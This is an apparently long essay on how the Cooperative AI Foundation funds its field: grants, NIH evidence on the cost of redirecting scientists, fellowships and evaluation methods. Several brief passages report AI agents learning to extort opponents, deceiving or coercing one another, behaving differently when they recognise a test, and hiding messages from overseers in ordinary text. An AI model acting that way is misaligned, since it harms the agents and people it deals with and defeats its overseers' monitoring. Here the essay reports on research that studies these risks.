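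The question about risk in the assessment of a proposal covers differential progress. The Cooperative AI Foundation counts a capability as beneficial if it raises social welfare "in a wide range of environments". It cites the ability to understand other agents as a doubtful case, since this ability also helps an agent manipulate them.

The $10 game shows why this is difficult to apply. One proposal might train agents to infer the lowest offer the other side will accept. If that limit is $4, a skilled agent offers $4 and avoids a failed deal. But if the limit is $2, the agent offers $2 and keeps $8, using the same skill to take advantage of the weaker party. Another proposal might build software through which both agents tell a neutral arbitrator their limits, and the arbitrator suggests a split. This also relies on understanding what the other side wants, but neither agent can exploit the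 information directly. A reviewer could reasonably prefer the arbitrator, although each agent would have a reason to exaggerate its limit.

Real research is often harder to sort. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Chris Lu and three colleagues trained an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what its opponent learns. They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The agent learned to extort simpler learning programs, but when both players used the method, they cooperated. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was then helping to fund the position of one of Lu's co-authors, Christian Schroeder de Witt, and in October 2022 it published a blog post on the method's "sweeping powers". It later gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London to extend opponent shaping to more complex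 games. A reviewer who predicted extortion and one who predicted cooperation would both have been right, because the result depends on whether one or both players use the method.

Tests on language models are little more help to reviewers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, concludes that these capabilities depend heavily on context and vary with the pair of models. This makes it hard for researchers to generalise from one pair of existing models to another, and harder still for reviewers to generalise from a proposal for work that will finish in two years.

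A forum post on common confusions about the field, *Cooperative AI*, offers a partial defence. It accepts that the capabilities are dangerous but argues that others are developing them anyway, so the field should study them as they emerge and work on promoting the beneficial ones. This is a fair description of language models, whose makers train them to be good at almost everything, but it is hard to reconcile with the criterion of neglectedness. A grant for a skill that will arrive soon anyway does little harm but also little good, while a grant that brings a skill forward also brings forward its harmful uses. Reviewers who score a new capability highly on neglectedness should therefore look harder at its risks.

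The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) responded by making research on evaluating capabilities a high priority in 2025. It said in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* that it was particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable uses from undesirable ones. It was already funding work on the assumption that differential development is possible, but it also invited research on how far this is true. CAIF gave one grant for evaluation research, of 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £50,000), to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. She is developing ways to measure the capabilities behind coercion, some of which also make an agent's promises more credible.

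Measurement carries risks, since a developer could train a model to do well on a test of coercion. It can also be unreliable. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warned that language models may behave differently when they recognise a simulated scenario as a test. It proposed breaking cooperative behaviour into component skills and tendencies and evaluating those separately.

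For their joint 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners adopted a blunter rule. Their research agenda excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, even at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. A proposal is out of scope if its main result would be a system that performs better and the safety analysis comes second, however the applicant frames it. Reviewers can apply this rule because it concerns what the researchers will deliver, so they do not have to predict everything that other people might do with it. But the rule would also exclude an agent that is simply better at reaching fair deals, which is close to what CAIF originally set out to support.

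### Founding a lab or funding a project

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose the recipients of its first grants before it was ready to accept applications. Its *Announcements* page described a "first major grant" of $500,000, covering 2021 to 2025, for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which the game theorist Vincent Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University. Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's founding funder, provided another $3 million. CAIF therefore supplied one-seventh of this funding, and an evaluator should not credit it with the whole lab.

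CAIF also helped Jakob Foerster start the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. It first announced $200,000 and later listed the grant as £166,370 for 2021 to 2023. Foerster already had a university post and a research programme, so the money was meant to help the lab grow faster.

A lab can pursue questions that nobody had thought of when the grant began. It also trains students and hosts visitors. FOCAL has run workshops, a visitor programme and an online seminar series. But the funder gives up most of its control over the research and depends heavily on one person. A project grant is easier to judge in advance and to end, but the team may return to its old subject afterwards.

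Both labs have produced work that other researchers in the field use. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, examines how game theory changes when the players are machines, which can be copied, inspected or simulated. The funders of the 2026 call cite the paper for the argument that these properties disrupt familiar ways of building trust but make new ones possible. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and so predict its move. They proved that simulation can make both players better off when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, but in some other games it makes both worse off.

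At Oxford, FLAIR followed its work on opponent shaping with JaxMARL, a software library that lets researchers run multi-agent learning experiments much faster on graphics chips. Schroeder de Witt also co-wrote a 2024 paper, led by Sumeet Motwani, on how AI agents could hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. The 2026 call cites the paper for an example of the dangers funders want researchers to test for.

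It is much harder to say what would not have happened without CAIF. Foerster had been publishing on opponent shaping since 2017, and Conitzer had spent most of his career on the game theory of artificial agents. FOCAL might well have opened with the $3 million alone. CAIF's clearest effect probably came through the Oxford post, because a lab can supervise more students and finish more papers if it has one more experienced researcher in its first two years.

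Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants went to projects. The table gives a selection from the lists the foundation published in 2024 and 2025.

| Recipients | Sum | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | How well language models negotiate, deceive and model others in conversation |
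| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Standard measures of how cooperative a new AI agent is |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Combining many people's preferences into one policy for an AI system |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | When learning agents begin to cooperate without their designers intending it |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | A usable definition of intention, including shared intention |
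| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | Whether training data can lead a model to acquire goals such as spite |

Several of these people already worked on related topics. Halpern had written for decades about how to reason formally about what agents know, and Procaccia about voting and fair division. CAIF was asking them to make a small change of direction, and there is good evidence from medical research that larger ones are expensive.

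### What it costs to move a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has made the most direct attempt to put a price on changing a scientist's direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for targeted calls. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a 2019 summary by Myers, explains that the calls he studied offered roughly $2 million to $3 million each for work on a narrow subject, such as children's brain tumours or therapy for opioid abuse. Scientists are free to ignore these calls, so their decisions to apply show how much money compensates them for a given change in direction.

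Myers first needed a measure of change. He used an algorithm developed for searching medical papers, which scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, by adding up their shared topics:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ*ⱼ* *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here λ(*j*, *x*) rises with the number of times document *x* mentions topic *j*, and *f*(*j*) is how common the topic is in the whole literature. The square root gives rare topics more weight. A shared topic that occurs in one of every 100 papers adds 50 times as much to the score as an equally prominent one that occurs in half of all papers. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications.

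In the article's online appendix, Myers illustrates the scale with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project would be about as similar to the Zika work as a test, also in rhesus monkeys, of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and an outsider would hardly notice the difference between the two projects.

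He then examined who applied, among about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Only about 5.5 in every 10,000 pairings led to an application. In one version of his model, raising the similarity between scientist and call by one standard deviation added about 16 applications per 10,000 pairings, while raising the money on offer by one standard deviation added about two. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

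Myers calculated the price of changing direction by comparing these two responses. He worked out how much extra money would leave a scientist equally willing to apply to a call one standard deviation further away. Because a large sum also attracts rivals, which lowers each applicant's chances, he used his model to predict how many other scientists each applicant should expect to compete against.

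Myers estimated that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction, but the dollar figure people often quote appears only in the early version of his paper. In the abstract of that 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, he estimated that a change of one standard deviation requires "a four-fold increase in funds, an extra $1 million per year". In the abstract of the 2020 article, he wrote only that a small change requires a substantial amount of funding in expectation. The article's appendix includes the fourfold increase but not the $1 million. In his 2019 summary, Myers estimated that a 30 per cent change requires roughly $4 million in expected funding (the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it), far more than any common NIH grant provides.

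Myers also asked whether targeted grants achieve anything. NIH reviewers score applications in groups defined by scientific subject, but institutes with separate budgets decide which ones to fund. An institute with more money that year can therefore fund a proposal while another institute rejects an equally good one. Myers compared such cases and found that applicants who won targeted grants published more than those who didn't, and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years.

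In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers judged the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research to be quite similar. In the 2020 version, he concluded that the extra cost of targeting "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. A test in the appendix gives reason for caution. Winning an ordinary grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's later papers, a measure of how often the journals that published them are cited, by about 8 per cent. Winning a targeted grant raised it by about 16 per cent, though that gap could easily be chance. When Myers added his fullest set of statistical controls, both gains were about 7 per cent. On this measure, any advantage of the targeted calls is still worth having, but it seems to come from attracting good applicants rather than from changing what they study.

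The estimated price may also be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they often design targeted calls to fill gaps where scientists were not proposing enough work. Some of those subjects may be unpopular because they are dull or unpromising, in which case part of the extra money would compensate scientists for an unattractive topic rather than for changing direction.

### Comparing that price with CAIF's grants

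CAIF's median grant by early 2025 was close to £150,000, or about $200,000, and its 2025 call allowed projects of up to two years. Over two years, that grant provides about $100,000 a year. Myers estimated in his working paper that an extra $1 million a year, ten times as much, would move an NIH scientist by a step that most people would not notice. At that rate, the whole $15 million behind CAIF would pay for a small change of direction by five scientists for three years.

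The comparison makes CAIF look better than it should, because applicants also have to consider the chance of rejection. Climate Change AI (2026), a nonprofit building a field of its own, awarded $1.7 million to 12 projects chosen from more than 400 submissions. The average winner received about $142,000, but the expected award per submission was at most $4,250. That would barely cover the time needed to write a good proposal, let alone compensate anyone for leaving a subject they knew. Most of these applicants presumably wanted to do the work anyway and needed some money for it.

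Paying researchers to change direction may well cost less in cooperative AI. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, while a theorist who changes topic needs no new equipment and a machine-learning researcher can use the same computers. NIH scientists can also skip a targeted call and apply to very large open competitions, so they have less reason to move than researchers whose own subject has little funding. The distance between auction theory and cooperative AI, for example, could also be much less than one of Myers's standard deviations, though nobody has measured it.

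AI researchers could be harder to persuade to change direction in other ways. A researcher considering a grant may also be considering a company job, at a salary no small charity can match. Methods in machine learning date quickly, so a researcher who spends a year learning another subject falls behind. CAIF can therefore learn very little from the dollar figure. The finding that closeness to past work matters much more than money is more likely to hold, because it reflects how specialists think as well as what their equipment costs.

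A small funder should look for people whose work is already close to the field, or who are too early in their careers to give up much by changing direction. CAIF has done both. In 2025 it opened a track offering early-career researchers up to £100,000 for up to 12 months, and told reviewers to consider whether the grant would advance a promising person's career.

Myers suggests another possibility, which is to pay scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. He knew of no grant with that purpose, since funders nearly always pay for research and expect papers in return. CAIF could offer an economist six months' salary to learn how to run experiments on language-model agents, and ask only for an honest account of whether the subject seemed worth pursuing. Some recipients would go back to their old work, but the grant would pay directly for training time, which an ordinary project grant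 covers only if the researcher hides it in the budget.

The effect fades after four or five years, which matters as much as the price. CAIF's 2025 call limited projects to two years, though CAIF has supported a few recipients for longer. Unless they then find a university job or another funder, many recipients will probably return to the subjects their colleagues reward.

### Publishing a call and choosing among the replies

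The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) opened its first regular grant programme in 2024, with four deadlines during the year and a deliberately broad scope, but it could not find enough projects to fund. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* reports that CAIF had funded three proposals for about £660,000 and was waiting for revised versions of two more, worth another £170,000. This was less than half of its grant budget. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and CAIF accepted none without conditions or revisions.

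Running the competition also took a lot of work. CAIF invited everybody to submit a full proposal, gave borderline ones the benefit of the doubt and wrote detailed comments on many that it rejected. Applicants often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance of being funded. Several applicants with promising ideas did not reapply, even though CAIF had encouraged them to revise. Senior outside researchers made the final recommendations. They had other priorities and changed from round to round, so nobody was clearly accountable for the decisions or learned much from earlier ones.

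For 2025, CAIF replaced the broad invitation with a list of specific research areas. Applicants first submitted two pages, and only the best went on to write a full proposal, which they could revise after reading reviewers' comments. CAIF's staff took over the final recommendations, while advisers kept the right to give an independent opinion. CAIF also cut the number of rounds from four to two a year. These changes may make the process slower for applicants. By comparison, the Foresight Institute sets four deadlines a year in its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security and aims to decide within eight weeks of each.

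CAIF also decided to accept a higher risk of rejecting a good idea early. It expected to save about 40 per cent of the resources it had used in the early stages while losing very few strong proposals. This can make sense even for a funder short of good projects, because it can use the time saved to improve proposals that are nearly good enough. It makes less sense for unfamiliar ideas from outsiders, which two pages may not be enough to explain, and some of the best proposals in a young field will be of this kind.

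There is decent evidence that expert reviewers can recognise good research. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better review scores had better results, even after controlling for each applicant's past record and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations. But NIH panels judge work in established subjects with many qualified reviewers. Funders also cannot learn from citations whether the work would have happened anyway or whether it did more harm than good. CAIF asks its reviewers to predict both, and nobody has tested how accurate their predictions are.

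In a small field, the best reviewers are often potential applicants too. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques have all advised CAIF and received its grants. CAIF allows advisers to apply and gives outside reviewers an important role in assessing their proposals. Barring advisers from applying would exclude many of the people most able to do the research.

### The joint call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced its largest funding call so far, worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supported the call. The maximum is about three times the total of the 12 grants CAIF had listed by the end of 2024. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years.

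The subject is what happens when large numbers of AI agents, built and deployed by different organisations, deal with one another. As Google DeepMind, in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), put the problem, most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. The partners asked for proposals in four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds are realistic simulated settings, such as marketplaces, in which researchers can safely observe many agents and repeat one another's experiments. The funders stress these most, because without them it is hard to compare results in the other areas.
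- The science of agent networks covers how groups of agents acquire abilities or goals that no member has alone, and how failures spread among them.
- Agent infrastructure means the systems through which agents prove who they are, build reputations and make binding commitments. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems, since replacements would struggle to displace them.
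- Oversight and control covers ways to detect collusion, trace a failure back to the agents that caused it, and intervene.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners also made neglectedness more concrete with a criterion they call "philanthropic fit". Reviewers ask whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. An applicant can answer with evidence about who would pay for the work and who would benefit, which is easier than predicting what every other research group will do.

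The exclusions are equally specific, unsurprisingly after the confusion of 2024, and they cover some subjects that CAIF has itself supported. The call excludes AI that helps humans cooperate, yet CAIF has given $213,707 to a Harvard project on negotiations in humanitarian crises. It also excludes purely conceptual or policy research, which would rule out a small CAIF-funded study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of the risks that interacting agents pose to international security. Game theorists can apply only if they have a credible way to extend their results to realistic language-model agents, a condition that some of FOCAL's early theory might not have met. If CAIF still thinks the field needs such work, it will have to set aside its own money for it.

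The terms of payment could also affect who is willing to change topic. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, normally funds longer projects through successive one-year awards, with later awards depending on progress. This protects the funder, but a researcher may hesitate to leave a secure subject for a post with only one year's guaranteed salary. Schmidt Sciences will pay more of the money upfront if a university's rules require it. Like CAIF, it limits indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10 per cent, so a university with higher overheads has to cover the difference.

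Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no awards on its blog by late October, and the partners appear to have announced none by early December. If nearly all the winners turn out to have published on interacting AI agents before June 2026, the call will have expanded an existing group's work. That may be valuable, but it is much easier than persuading other scientists to join the group.

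## Fellowships and training for new researchers

A fellowship supports a person through a period of training rather than a particular piece of work. Students choosing a doctoral subject give up little by picking cooperative AI, so recruiting them should cost much less than Myers estimated for established scientists. But the funder has to wait longer for results. A student who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2031, and can then take a job in another subject.

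### Choices in designing a fellowship

Funders can support researchers at any stage from the undergraduate degree to the first job after a doctorate. Undergraduates have made few commitments, but selectors have little evidence of their ability, and most are years away from publishing anything. Postdoctoral researchers can do useful work within months, but they have usually spent five years studying another subject. Doctoral students fall in between, and the best time to reach them is before they settle on a thesis topic.

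A full stipend can let a student study a subject that no supervisor has money to fund. The *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, cover tuition and a $40,000 annual stipend for five years, plus $10,000 for research expenses. The institute also refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. Top-ups, which add to a student's existing funding, can support more people with the same money, but they mostly help those who already have a place and a supervisor.

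The length of a fellowship involves a similar trade-off. Three months is enough for someone to find out whether the subject suits them, but seldom enough to finish a paper. Several years of support gives a student security, but the funder may take longer to discover that it chose the wrong person. Many funders compromise by promising several years and renewing the award annually.

A short fellowship also has to provide mentors. Doctoral students already have a supervisor, but that supervisor may know little about cooperative AI, so introductions to other researchers can help them more than money. Fellows who start together learn from one another and may work together for years. A funder who spreads awards across universities has to pay for meetings to get this benefit.

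The hardest choice is whether to fund people who are already committed to the field or newcomers. Suppose that 90 per cent of committed applicants would stay in the field without a fellowship and 95 per cent with one, while for newcomers the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. Ten fellowships for committed applicants would then add half a researcher on average, and ten for newcomers would add two. But a funder that judges its fellowships by retention would choose the committed applicants, because 95 per cent of them would stay, compared with 30 per cent of newcomers. Committed applicants may also do better work with more support, which this calculation leaves out.

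### CAIF's PhD fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation invited applications for its first PhD fellowship in 2024, from students anywhere in the world who had started a doctorate or were about to. Applicants sent a CV, a two-page proposal and two reference letters. The foundation offered to bring each fellow's income up to $40,000 a year, and to pay tuition where a student needed it. It promised to renew the award every year until the end of the doctorate as long as the student kept working on cooperative AI, even if their research changed direction within the field.

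So a student with a $25,000 stipend would get $15,000 from CAIF, and one with $40,000 would get no living money. This directs funds to the students who have the least. But a fellow who wins another scholarship loses the same amount from CAIF, and so has little financial reason to apply for one. CAIF also refused to pay tuition that a university or supervisor would normally cover, because some of its money would otherwise have replaced theirs.

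CAIF chose 16 fellows for 2025. Tilli put the number of applications at 150, an acceptance rate of 10.7 per cent, but CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reported 177, a rate of 9.0 per cent. For 2026 CAIF chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 5.8 per cent. CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) described this as a 35 per cent increase in applications, which fits the figure of 177. An increase from 150 would be 60 per cent. CAIF has not explained the discrepancy, but the lower figure may leave out incomplete or ineligible applications.

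In the second round, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) changed its funding much more than the size of its cohort. It limited support to three years and covered living expenses only for "a number of exceptional candidates", whom it calls Scholars. They ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants, or two or three people out of 240 applications. The most CAIF could spend on living expenses therefore fell from $640,000 a year for the first cohort to about $120,000 for the second. Actual spending was probably lower in both years, because many students had other income.

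All 14 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) fellows for 2026 receive annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, travel money for CAIF events, publicity for their research and the chance to work with CAIF's researchers and advisers. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, an advertisement for the programme, also listed early access to new AI models where available. The benefits summary in CAIF's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, for which applications close on 20 December 2026, lists only budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing and access to a community of researchers. It does not mention living expenses. If CAIF has stopped covering these altogether, the fellowship can no longer fund new PhD places, though it can still help students who already have a funded place.

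Many fellows already had ties to the field when they applied. At least eight of the 30 in the first two cohorts had a supervisor whose work CAIF had already funded, such as Conitzer, Foerster or Procaccia, and one worked for CAIF as a research engineer. This is partly because CAIF selects for a clear commitment to problems of cooperation among AI systems. Its other two criteria are academic excellence and the potential impact of the research. But the 2026 cohort includes students of statistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction, who might otherwise have had less contact with the field.

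### Three months in Cape Town

Other organisations do some of the earlier training. At least five of the 30 PhD fellows had been through MATS, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety work under an experienced researcher. One of them had worked there with Jesse Clifton on multi-agent systems. CAIF can recruit such people after another organisation has paid to test their research ability.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship took place in Cape Town from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran it with the University of Cape Town, and CAIF provided part of the funding, research oversight and many of the mentors. The organisers borrowed their method from PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which runs a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.

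The organisers published their plan on Manifund, a website where charities raise money for projects. They expected each fellow to cost about $20,500. Of this, 46 per cent was for the stipend, 10 per cent for accommodation, 2 per cent for computing and 9 per cent for the salaries of research managers, who guide fellows between meetings with their mentors. Ten fellows would cost about as much as five years of living expenses for one Future of Life Institute fellow. CAIF had pledged $100,000 and another fund had given $30,000, enough for six fellows. The organisers thought six were too few to learn from one another and wanted 12 to 15.

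More than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship and ten took part, from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and China, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Their mentors included Conitzer and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. One fellow built a test of whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information, and two others built a tool in which agents deliberate on people's behalf. Two of the foundation's first PhD fellows returned as staff, Claude Formanek as a research manager and Ratip Emin Berker as an assistant mentor.

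An acceptance rate of 1 per cent shows demand, but it also means that many people spend time on unsuccessful applications. If each applicant spent five hours on the form, the total was 5,000 hours, about as many as the ten fellows together spent in the programme. A short first form would save most of that time. The applications also provide a list of people interested in cooperative AI, and many of those rejected could take CAIF's online course or join a local reading group for almost nothing.

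### Summer schools

A summer school costs less per person than a fellowship and reaches more people, but it lasts less than a week. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) describes how more than 65 students and early-career professionals met in Marlow, England, that July. Conitzer and Kate Larson taught game theory, Michael Wellman explained why it is hard to evaluate agents that keep adapting to one another, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, spoke about online deliberation. Participants presented their own research and could question the speakers in small groups. CAIF mixed computer scientists with social scientists and people who study complex systems because few students have trained in all the subjects the field needs.

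In August 2026 CAIF brought only 45 people to Victoria College in Toronto for five days and gave the second half to project work. Teams first worked out how their research was meant to lead to a benefit, then looked for weaknesses in one another's plans. The winning team proposed to study whether changing what two agents know could make a one-off bargain better for both.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) names eight people who won a prize or honourable mention for a project or poster. Four were the foundation's PhD fellows and two had just finished the Cape Town fellowship. The foundation may be helping the same people through several stages of training, as a career path should. But the overlap also suggests that the school partly serves people the foundation already knows. Tilli's finding that 74 per cent of those at the 2024 school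 felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field does not rule this out, because the keenest students are the most likely to attend.

### The cut-off method

The cut-off method, or regression discontinuity, reduces selection effects by comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. Suppose reviewers score applicants out of 100 and everyone with 80 or more wins a fellowship. Applicants with 95 are probably much better than those with 60, but an applicant with 80 differs little from one with 79. If the share who become professors rises slowly with the score and then jumps at 80, the fellowship is the most likely cause of the jump.

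In symbols, where *Y* is the later outcome, *s* the score and *c* the cut-off, the effect is

τ = lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *s*]

The estimated effect of an award is the average outcome for applicants who score just above the funding line minus the average for those just below it. The method works only if the score determines who wins, nobody can adjust scores to get a favoured applicant over the line, and nothing else changes at the line. It also measures the effect only for applicants near the line, so it doesn't show how an award affects the strongest ones.

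In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Dutch Veni grant, which gives €250,000 to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. They compared applicants ranked one or two places above the funding line with those one or two places below it. Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the near-misses. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the Veni itself. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 per cent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the near-misses.

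The near-misses were also less likely to apply for the mid-career grant (40 per cent did, compared with 59 per cent of the winners), although they had not left academia or the country more often. Among applicants, about 25 per cent of near-misses and 44 per cent of winners succeeded. If the winners who applied had succeeded only at the near-misses' rate, about 15 per cent of all winners would have received the mid-career grant. Higher application rates therefore explain roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, and higher success rates explain the rest.

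The Veni grant had no detectable effect on how many papers scientists published or how often others cited them. This is rather discouraging for a government. If the number of professorships is fixed, the grant may have decided which of two equally good people got one without improving Dutch science. A field-builder could still benefit, because the field gains a professor if the winner works on cooperative AI and the applicant who narrowly missed out would have worked on something else. If both would have worked on cooperative AI, the field gains nothing.

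The cut-off method can still mislead if researchers follow only some of the applicants. In a study of junior scientists reported by Physics World, 703 people narrowly missed an NIH grant and 656 narrowly won one. The near-misses who carried on later wrote a larger share of highly cited papers than the winners, which suggested that the setback had helped them. *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding*, an abstract by a team led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University, re-examined this result and the Dutch one with data on over 80,000 applications to seven funders. The advantage of early winners in later competitions largely held up. But according to the Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the apparent benefit of rejection is probably due to selection, because rejected scientists are more likely to apply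 again if their work has gone well in the meantime. Fellowship evaluators should therefore follow everyone near the cut-off, including those who gave up.

### Evidence from other fellowships

The study closest to CAIF's programme concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship, which gives American doctoral students three years of support. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 students who won the award or received an honourable mention, which carries no money, between 1995 and 2005. It matched winners with runners-up who had looked similar beforehand. The award raised the chance of finishing the doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points. Winners also published more, were cited more and wrote more often with their supervisors, which eased a worry that independent money would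 isolate them. The award had no statistically significant effect on whether their first job was on the tenure track, the American route to a permanent post.

Results for funding later in a career are mixed. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of winning later research awards by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch government discussion paper, used the cut-off method to study a grant for young researchers to work abroad. It found no significant effect on publications, citations or the number of co-authors, and rejected applicants were just as likely to stay in academia.

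*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) examines 814 finalists in competitions run by Britain's Medical Research Council, half of whom won. The study weights winners and unsuccessful finalists to make the groups similar in age, past publications, earlier funding and other characteristics. Winners later received more research money, but overall they had no more publications or citations. Women who won had more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. The 24 women interviewed, 14 of whom had taken maternity leave during the award, stressed the value of protected time and mentoring.

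This evidence is useful to a funder designing benefits, but both main findings need care. The difference between the estimates for women and men is only suggestive. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in twelve. Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere, which gives a cleaner comparison between having a grant and having none. But those 45 found funding without the council, so leaving them out probably makes the award look more valuable than it was.

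The best-known evidence on how funders should support the researchers they select comes from a study of established scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biologists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and fixed objectives. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving most weight to those most like the HHMI group beforehand, and measured how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments. HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also produced 35 per cent more flops, defined as papers with fewer citations than any they had written before, as one would expect if they were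 taking more risks.

HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from freedom. A 23-year-old also may not benefit from the same freedom as a proven biologist. CAIF lets fellows change their project as long as they stay in the field, which seems a sensible compromise. Annual renewal gives less security than HHMI's long terms, but that matters less if CAIF refuses renewal only when a student has left the field.

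### Following CAIF's near-misses

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could use the cut-off method without changing whom it picks. It already screens applications and sends the better ones to a full review by staff and outside researchers. It could ask these reviewers for a single final score, record the ranking and set the cut-off before looking at the names again. If staff then moved an applicant up to balance the subjects in the cohort, they would need to record that too, because too many such changes would make the cut-off meaningless.

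Five years after the selection decision, an assistant could record whether each applicant near the cutoff had a research job and what share of their papers concerned cooperative AI. Public web pages would supply most of this information for both fellows and rejected applicants. Applicants should give permission for the follow-up when they apply, because rejected applicants rarely answer surveys.

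This comparison is difficult because the numbers are small. Suppose half of the near-misses are working in the field after five years and the fellowship raises the share to 70 per cent among fellows, a much bigger effect than the NSF award had on any career outcome. With 14 fellows and 14 near-misses, CAIF would have less than one chance in five of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard. Even if the data showed 70 and 50 per cent, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 36 points either way, so the results would be consistent with either a very large benefit or some harm.

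The table shows how many people CAIF would need in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting effects of different sizes. Its last column counts only four fellows a year who were narrowly selected, because the top-ranked fellows are well above the selection cutoff.

| Share in the field without and with the fellowship | People needed in each group | Years of data, using all 14 fellows | Years of data, using 4 narrow winners |
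|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 3 | 10 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 7 | 24 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 28 | 97 |

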